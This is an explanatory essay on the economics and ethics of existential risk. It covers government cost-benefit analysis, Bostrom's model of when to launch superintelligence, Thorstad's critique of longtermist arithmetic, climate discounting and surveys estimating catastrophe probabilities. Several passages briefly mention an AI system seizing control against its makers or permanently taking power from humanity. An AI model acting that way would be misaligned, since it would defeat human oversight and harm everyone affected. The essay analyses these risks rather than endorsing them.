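A large enough risk is a serious matter even if nobody counts except the living. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of an event that kills everyone amounts to

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected deaths.

About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year. Counting only people alive today, lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives in expectation. If the 10^16 future lives also count, the same reduction would save ten trillion lives in expectation, about 1.2 million times as many.

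If only people alive today count, the case for prioritizing existential risk therefore depends on reducing that risk by a noticeable amount. Bostrom's example, a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, would save 82 existing people in expectation. That is worth doing if it is cheap, but many hospitals save more people.

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this reasoning to the United States government. Carl Shulman was an adviser to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley a philosopher at Oxford. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Most of their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, he estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from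 AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. The world's population should remain below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five people in nine. Allowing for Americans who die of something else first, each has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade. That is roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

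Shulman and Thornley then list measures to lower the risk, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To value the lives saved, they use a method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Economists look at how much people pay for safer products, or how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs, and work out what a population would spend to prevent one death. The lowest figure that the Department of Transportation used for 2021 was about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley round each American's reduction in risk down to 0.055 percentage points, which gives

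0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives,

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. At 7% a year, the highest discount rate in official use, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is $517 billion. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

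The result depends most on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that resemble this one as far as anyone knows, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even for living Americans at a reduction of about 0.08 points, so a slightly more pessimistic judgement would reverse the result. Ord's 10% estimate for AI may also overstate the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people, because an AI system could permanently take power from humanity without killing that many.

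The argument is strongest for pandemics because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the biological measures would cost. AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the package, so on the same cautious figures they would pay for themselves if they lowered the risk by about 0.002 percentage points.

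The sums also leave out people outside the United States, who are almost everyone who would benefit. Preventing a catastrophe that has a 0.1% probability saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, and fewer than one in twenty-five of them is American. The Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the social cost of carbon, the money value of all the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners in the same way when assessing catastrophes.

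### Where cost-benefit analysis stops

Someone who accepts Bostrom's total would want governments to go much further. Shulman and Thornley give the examples of building self-sustaining underground colonies, paying researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, and cutting pensions and medical care to pay for these measures. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", since they think voters would reject such a programme and governments should not impose it.

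Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a compromise in which governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, then spend as much more as citizens would willingly pay out of concern for the future. The extra money could fund refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild, though these refuges do little for most people now alive. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

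Public opinion on the subject seems easy to shift. In a survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of participants judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much better. Because the answers changed this much with the wording, they don't show a settled willingness to pay.

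Shulman and Thornley claim that their policy would lower existential risk almost as much as a strict longtermist policy, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and spreads, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers the combined risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

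A policy that reduces risk "almost as much" as a stricter one may not satisfy a supporter of the total view. If the cheaper policy left 0.01 percentage points of avoidable risk in place, the expected loss on Bostrom's low estimate would be a trillion lives. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is that voters might accept the compromise, whereas a government that tried the stricter policy would lose power.

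### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Counting only the living can also favour taking risks, as Bostrom shows in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. People alive today will die within decades unless medicine changes drastically, and superintelligence might change it. The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and keeps it for life. Life expectancy is then about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

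(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a 97% risk of death, the average person still expects 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years of life. The result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also be read as the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, the same calculation would justify a treatment that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Few people would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy is too crude a guide when so many lives are at stake.

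Later versions of the model allow waiting while researchers make the technology safer. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime, the best delay is 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50% and 15.5 years when it starts at 95%. Bostrom's formula implies that both launches happen when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. Another year of work would then lower the risk by just under two percentage points, but about 2% of people would be expected to die that year whom a successful launch would have saved. Launching at that risk means 1.5 billion expected deaths.

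Bostrom then changes how the model values extra years of life. For a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay changes as he adds each assumption:

| Assumption added | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None: all years of life count equally | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for 3% less per year | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less the longer a life already is | 8.4 years |

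Another refinement of the model assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study a finished system. Bostrom then often finds it best to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The elderly and the sick gain most from an early launch, while young and healthy people have time to wait. Better medicine from another source would also justify a longer delay, by decades in some versions of the model.

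Safety research is still no less valuable to existing people. If it removed half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, the same formula would give a launch after 3.9 years at a risk of about 3.4%. Compared with the slower case, that would save more than a billion lives in expectation and bring the benefits sooner. The model counts against long delays, but it doesn't show that AI risk is unimportant.

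### Whether the model answers the right question

In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom declined to defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would hold after weighing everything. He suggested that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament", where a person gives some weight to several theories. The paper also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into secret military programmes. It adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

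These disclaimers do not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of advancing a bold claim (here, that humanity should hurry) and retreating under attack to a modest one (that hurrying follows from certain assumptions). He also blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. Häggström has some grounds for the complaint, since Bostrom's paper ends with a practical motto and says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

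Häggström also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but mostly leaves out what they want. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. Many people care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and Häggström says he does too. A person-affecting theory could count these wishes, because the people who hold them already exist. Counting them would lower the highest acceptable risk by an amount that depends on how strong the wishes are, but the model has no term for them.

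His last complaint is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the risk, though he concedes that requiring everyone to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban. In the online discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. This defends doing the calculation but leaves open who would decide for humanity.

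One commenter argued that governments already care about people not yet born, citing climate rules that look decades ahead and plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens, and that by borrowing to pay for present consumption they may even leave future generations worse off on balance. Another commenter noted that emissions have kept rising through decades of debate. Governments evidently give future people some weight, but much less than Bostrom's 2013 argument requires and more than his 2026 model allows.

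## How long a reduction in risk lasts

Even if every future life counts in full, preventing a catastrophe this century saves those lives only if nothing else ends humanity soon afterwards. Similarly, rescuing a healthy child from drowning saves perhaps seventy years of life, while rescuing a dying man may save a few weeks. In estimating 10^16 future lives, Bostrom assumes that humanity will last another billion years if it gets past the present danger.

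### Thorstad's simple model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates what happens if the danger never goes away. He uses a model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this century adds v(1 − r) to the expected total, the next adds v(1 − r)², and so on:

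v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that some effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century and everything they can expect after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The effort is therefore worth

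(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries on average. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds one point and protects a future worth fifty centuries. Either reduction is worth half a century, and even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

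Bostrom measures his reduction in percentage points, so r no longer cancels. A cut of Δp is worth Δp × v/r. In his Earth scenario a billion people live for a hundred years each, which makes v a billion lives per century. With a 20% risk in every century, his cut of one millionth of a percentage point saves

10^-8 × 10^9 ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives.

Bostrom's figure was 10^8 lives, two million times the 50 estimated here. If each century had today's 8.2 billion people instead of one billion, the same cut in risk would save 410 lives, five times the 82 it would save among people already alive. Future people would still matter more in total than present people, but no longer by a factor of millions.

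Larger cuts in risk are still very valuable in Thorstad's model. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth a tenth of a century of human life, or 820 million lives at today's population. Thorstad also allows that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of living people alone, as Shulman and Thornley argue. But his model casts doubt on Bostrom's further claim that even a minute cut outweighs any ordinary good.

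### One century's risk and the risk over all centuries

Bostrom's sum requires a cut in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over the whole period. Over N centuries with the same risk r, the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

Even small risks add up over a billion years, which is ten million centuries. Bentham's Bulldog, who rejects Thorstad's conclusion, gives the example of a risk of one in 100,000 every thousand years, which would leave humanity with less than a 0.005% chance of lasting that long.

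In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts, Thorstad works backwards from Bostrom's 10^-8. For humanity to have even that chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk would have to be below about 1.8 in a million per century (he gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put the current figure at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. If the risk would otherwise stay at that level, Bostrom's apparently tiny cut would require a huge improvement in every century to come. Thorstad calls Bostrom's estimate "badly misleading" for this reason, though not strictly false.

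The criticism assumes that risk stays constant. If later centuries would be safe anyway, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 raises the chance of surviving the full billion years by almost the same amount. In either case, the value of a cut is its size, Δp, multiplied by the length of the future that survivors of this century can expect. Bostrom takes that length to be a billion years, while in Thorstad's model it is five centuries.

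Perhaps people today could also lower the risk in later centuries, for example by founding institutions that last. But in the simple model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth only N centuries of human life. Lowering the risk in every future century from 20% to 18% would be worth five-ninths of a century, and even lowering it to 2% would be worth only 45 centuries.

Keeping risk low over many generations would also require each generation to cooperate with successors it cannot monitor or punish. If one generation runs a 10% risk, the next hundred thousand would have to run no risk to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million.

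The value of a century could grow instead of staying constant. Thorstad considers a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%. If value grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the cut is worth half a century. If it grows with the square of the time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions, the cut is worth 60.5 centuries. With a starting risk of 0.2%, the three figures rise to 50, about 50,000 and about 75 million centuries. Growth can therefore restore very large values, but mainly for people who already think the risk in later centuries is low.

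### Dangers that remain

A project usually addresses one danger and leaves the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which gives 10^16 years of life at stake. Thorstad repeats their calculation with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, and then supposes that the cut lasts only for this century. The cost of saving one year of life changes as follows, for a high and a low estimate of the biological risk:

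| Assumption | Biological risk of 2% per century | Biological risk of 0.005% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No other dangers | $0.125 | $50 |
| Total risk of 20%, cut lasts for ever | $50 | $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, cut lasts one century | $250 | $100,000 |

Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so the biological project could still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. When the calculation includes other dangers and limits the reduction in risk to one century, these charities do better than the project on both estimates.

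Background risk, the threat that remains after a given danger has been reduced, affects climate policy much less than it affects Bostrom's estimate. If extinction risk is 20% per century, there is an 80% chance that people will be alive to benefit from avoiding a flood in 2126, and a 64% chance for a flood in 2226. The expected benefits of cutting emissions therefore fall by a fifth after one century and by about a third after two, while Bostrom's estimate falls by a factor of two million. A high and permanent risk of extinction favours causes whose benefits arrive early.

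### The time of perils

Many people who think this century is dangerous expect later ones to be safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations enter a "time of perils" when they invent powerful technology. They then either learn to limit its use or die out. Parfit called the present the hinge of history and thought humanity would be safer if it survived the next few centuries. Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also thinks the danger could be temporary.

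Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and a lower level s in every century after that. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of its future is v/s, so Bostrom's cut in risk saves an expected 10^-8 × 10^9 ÷ s, or 10/s, lives.

| Risk in each later century | Lives saved by a cut of 10^-8 this century |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 10 million |
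| Zero for a billion years | 100 million |

The 20% risk this century does not affect the results. A person can think the present is extremely dangerous and still accept Bostrom's figure, as long as they expect almost perfect safety afterwards.

Safety also has to arrive soon for a reduction in risk to be worth much. Thorstad returns to the 10% cut in a 20% risk and supposes that the risk eventually falls to 0.1%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. (The text of his paper gives 160, but his formula and table give 16.) If the period lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1, because humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving it. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. That person should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but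 if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

A reader of Thorstad's series proposed a less extreme case, with a 10% risk in each of the next ten centuries and a one-in-a-million risk in each century after that. Removing one part in 100 million of this century's risk would then save about 390,000 lives. (The reader's own figure is 1.4 million, which doesn't follow from the stated assumptions.) Someone who gave this scenario only a 5% chance of being right could still expect to save about 19,000 lives, compared with ten in the simple model. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, also extends the model to risks that vary and to cuts that last for different periods.

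### Reasons to expect safety, and Thorstad's doubts

If new technology has raised the risk, more powerful technology might raise it further in the future. Thorstad therefore asks what would make the risk fall far enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire prudence, patience and a concern for the whole group. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how much it would reduce the risk. He takes unity as an example. A government that protects 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many citizens if it protected everyone, so he thinks it would care at most twenty times as much about preventing extinction. For India or China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Even a twentyfold increase is far less than the change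 he thinks necessary. His limit is rough, because a united world might also end arms races, which could reduce the danger without anyone caring more about it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner takes an idea that economists first applied to pollution and extends it to other dangers. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose in a disaster. A sensible society would therefore move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In his model, risk rises with the output of goods and falls with the output of safety. Under certain conditions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

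Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it covers the most important dangers. Consumption causes greenhouse emissions, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from advances in knowledge. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. Aschenbrenner analyses the case where societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but countries tend to leave protecting the world to one another. The argument is stronger for climate change, because growing wealth is more directly connected to both its cause and its remedy.

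Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, so removing it would barely change his estimate of one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth, and he suspects that people who could release a deadly pathogen on Earth could also carry it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia, which is too late to help during a short time of perils.

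Thorstad sets aside one further reason, that AI itself might end the danger, saying only that the question is too complicated for his paper. A superintelligence with good aims could, for example, prevent anyone from building weapons that threaten humanity. This omission leaves a large gap, because many of his intended readers consider AI both the greatest threat and the most likely route to lasting safety.

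*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, adds that some risks are not repeated. Nuclear war could happen in any year while the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence might be a single transition, after which survivors would not face the same danger again. Superintelligence may also prove impossible, in which case it never posed a risk. Treating a risk of this kind as a new 10% chance of extinction in every century would exaggerate the chance that it eventually kills everyone.

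The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author could offer only a personal judgement, but was confident that 0.5% was too low. Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. If there is a 5% chance that later centuries carry no risk for a billion years, his reduction in risk saves at least five million lives in expectation. If the chance is 0.5%, it saves at least 500,000.

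This reply works against Thorstad's most pessimistic result, but nearly all of the expected value now comes from one hopeful scenario. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay pointed out that the case then depends on a technology powerful enough to remove every other danger, which will put off people who do not expect superintelligence. Thorstad's arguments show that anyone who relies on Bostrom's larger numbers needs a reason to expect a safe future, though they do not show that such a future is too improbable to consider.

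### Discounting the future

Economists who study climate policy also have to decide how much weight to give later benefits. Most use a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's weight falls for each year it is delayed. They do this for three reasons.

Pure impatience gives well-being less weight simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this, since they hold that pain matters equally whenever it occurs. Growing wealth is a better reason for discounting money, because an extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Finally, humanity may die out before a benefit arrives. Economists often combine the three in the formula

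discount rate on money = δ + η × g,

where δ covers impatience and the chance of extinction, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The number η, known as relative risk aversion, says how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

The Stern Review, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, rejected pure impatience. It set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for extinction. Over a century that amounts to

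1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

With η at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, the Review's discount rate on money was about 1.4%. A higher rate makes little difference over a few years and an enormous difference over centuries, as the present value of a benefit worth £1 million when it arrives shows:

| Discount rate per year | Benefit in 100 years | Benefit in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £905,000 | £607,000 |
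| 1.5% | £226,000 | £585 |
| 4% | £19,800 | 0.3 pence |

The Stern Review concluded that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever", and possibly 20% or more. It called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, the economist William Nordhaus (2006) agreed that countries should put a price on carbon, but he favoured modest cuts at first and sharper ones later, when people would be richer. He traced most of the disagreement to the Review's near-zero value of δ. In one of the Review's more severe scenarios, warming costs 2.9% of world output in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, so much of the total loss falls on people who will live centuries from now.

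Nordhaus illustrated the problem with a hypothetical "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost the world 0.01% of its output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, by the Stern Review's method, people today should be willing to pay 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. A simpler calculation with a constant population gives about 8%, which is still a great deal for so small a loss. Bostrom similarly argues that a slight improvement to a very long future outweighs a large sacrifice now. Someone who finds Nordhaus's example absurd has some reason to distrust both the Review's conclusion and Bostrom's.

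Nordhaus preferred discount rates that match what people earn on investments. If consumption grows by 2% a year and investments return 6%, for example, the formula gives a δ of 4% when η is 1, or zero when η is 3. He complained that the Review had chosen low values for both. His approach has the advantage of comparing climate policy with other investments that would also benefit future people. But market returns reflect the choices of people who save and borrow today, not those of people yet to be born, so the returns are weak evidence about how much future people's well-being ought to count.

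The choice of discount rate affects climate change and extinction differently. Growing wealth is a reason to give less weight to a future loss of income, but a life is not worth less to the person living it because that person is rich. Pure impatience reduces the weight of both future income and future lives. At 1.5% a year, a life 500 years from now would count for less than a thousandth of a life today, so nearly all of Bostrom's 10^16 lives would count for almost nothing. People who reject impatience still have to allow for the chance of extinction. If Stern's 0.1% annual chance continued forever, Thorstad's model would value Bostrom's reduction in risk at about 105 lives.

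Stern's rate of 0.1% a year seems too high for the very long run. It implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought it was at least ten times too high. Suppose the true yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then the average of about 0.005% and 37%, or 18%. A constant rate of 0.017%, which is much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's, would give the same chance. Uncertainty about the rate therefore lengthens the expected future, because most of the long futures occur if the rate is low.

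### The Paradox of Doom

People's discount rates could also rise with the risk. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that when people start to see extinction as more likely, they become less patient and so less willing to pay to prevent it.

In this model, each person faces a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity faces a yearly chance M of extinction. A purely selfish person multiplies next year's well-being by (1 − m)(1 − M). A person who cares equally about later members of the family can expect children to replace those who die. If births exactly balance deaths, m drops out and the multiplier becomes 1 − M. M remains because extinction would kill the children too.

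Suppose such a person's estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1% a year. A benefit due in 50 years would then keep about 61% of its value, compared with 95% at the lower risk, so investments with distant benefits, including cuts in emissions, become less attractive. Growiec and Prettner see this as one explanation for why societies spend too little on climate change, pandemics and AI safety, and warn that this neglect could raise the risk further.

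They allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk of extinction. This exception covers most of what Bostrom recommends, because the spending is meant to lower that risk. The paradox applies more directly to projects whose benefits come late but that don't reduce the risk. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is the same in every century, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is, while removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high.

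The effect on behaviour may also be small. Growiec and Prettner leave out every other source of impatience, but they cite experiments in which adults discount the future by about 33% a year on average. They also cite economic models that use about 5%. If people already discount at 5%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points in the perceived risk of extinction raises the rate only to about 6%. The paper has no data on whether people who learn about existential risk actually save less or support less spending on prevention.

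## How likely a technological catastrophe is

Technology has never caused human extinction, so every estimate of that risk depends on judgement. In 2002, after reviewing the possible disasters, Bostrom wrote that it "would be misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame, so his figure isn't comparable with forecasts for this century. He called it a subjective opinion, and added that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

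In 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. These estimates may be skewed upward, because few people who think the risk is negligible spend years studying it.

### A conference poll and Ord's estimates

In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people at an Oxford conference on such risks for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom urged caution because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and because they suspected several biases, including a tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Their list of risks did not include climate change, but some respondents added it.

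The median respondent gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people, and the same chance that it would kill everyone. For the worst engineered pandemic, the median was 10% for at least a billion deaths and 2% for extinction. Respondents apparently expected that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone, while a pandemic that deadly would leave survivors.

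In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, which includes a permanent collapse or a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He puts the total at one in six and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, figures covered in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). He puts AI at one in ten, unforeseen human-made dangers at one in 30, and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian regimes at one in 50. He gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage one in 1,000 each.

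Ord warns that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate were three times too high for AI and three times too low for climate change, AI would still carry about eleven times the existential risk. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, doubts that a factor of three is wide enough. If the estimates were off by a factor of ten in those same directions, both risks would be 1%.

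MichaelA also points out that Ord doesn't make clear what his one in ten estimate for "unaligned" AI covers. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control against its makers' wishes, but he mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines without saying whether the estimate includes them.

Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that existential risk from climate change had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen. He attributed the rise in nuclear risk to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the coming end of the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. For AI, he described some changes that lower the risk, such as systems that learn from human writing, and others that raise it, such as a race between the world's largest companies.

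### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, tried to improve on such guesses by making people defend them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the results. The institute recruited experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Williams, who worked with the institute on its biological forecasts, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants could earn money by persuading others.

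In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the organisers explains that a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

Few people changed their minds. In the online discussion of the results, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another wondered whether loyalty to a team had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical. 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

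People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Evidence about viruses has little bearing on AI, so part of the disagreement probably comes from people's general outlook.

The estimates for particular dangers differ even more than the totals:

| Danger | 2008 poll: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
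|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% |

Ord's AI figure may be higher partly because he counts outcomes in which humanity survives without control of its future. That can hardly explain why his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure. Ord also thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction.

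Even the low estimates imply many expected deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to 31 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 820,000. But the size of a risk limits how much anyone can gain by reducing it. If the superforecasters are right about AI, eliminating the danger would raise humanity's chance of survival by less than half a percentage point.

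*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) covers 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that AI models went on to reach on three standard tests, and superforecasters had underestimated progress even more.

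This is a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' low figure for AI, but it doesn't directly support a high one, because a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is. The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the results so far are little help in judging which side is right about extinction.

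### Newer surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on methods. AlexChalk (2025) reports in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the median answer in 2023 was about a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That question was broader than the tournament's because it set no deadline and included other outcomes as bad as extinction.

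One respondent, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism or saying what the imagined AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know what most researchers believe. Both can be right, since a survey can accurately measure how worried researchers are even if their worry has little support.

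A panel in May and June 2026 tried to be more specific. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts were:

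| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70% would arrive at roughly

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

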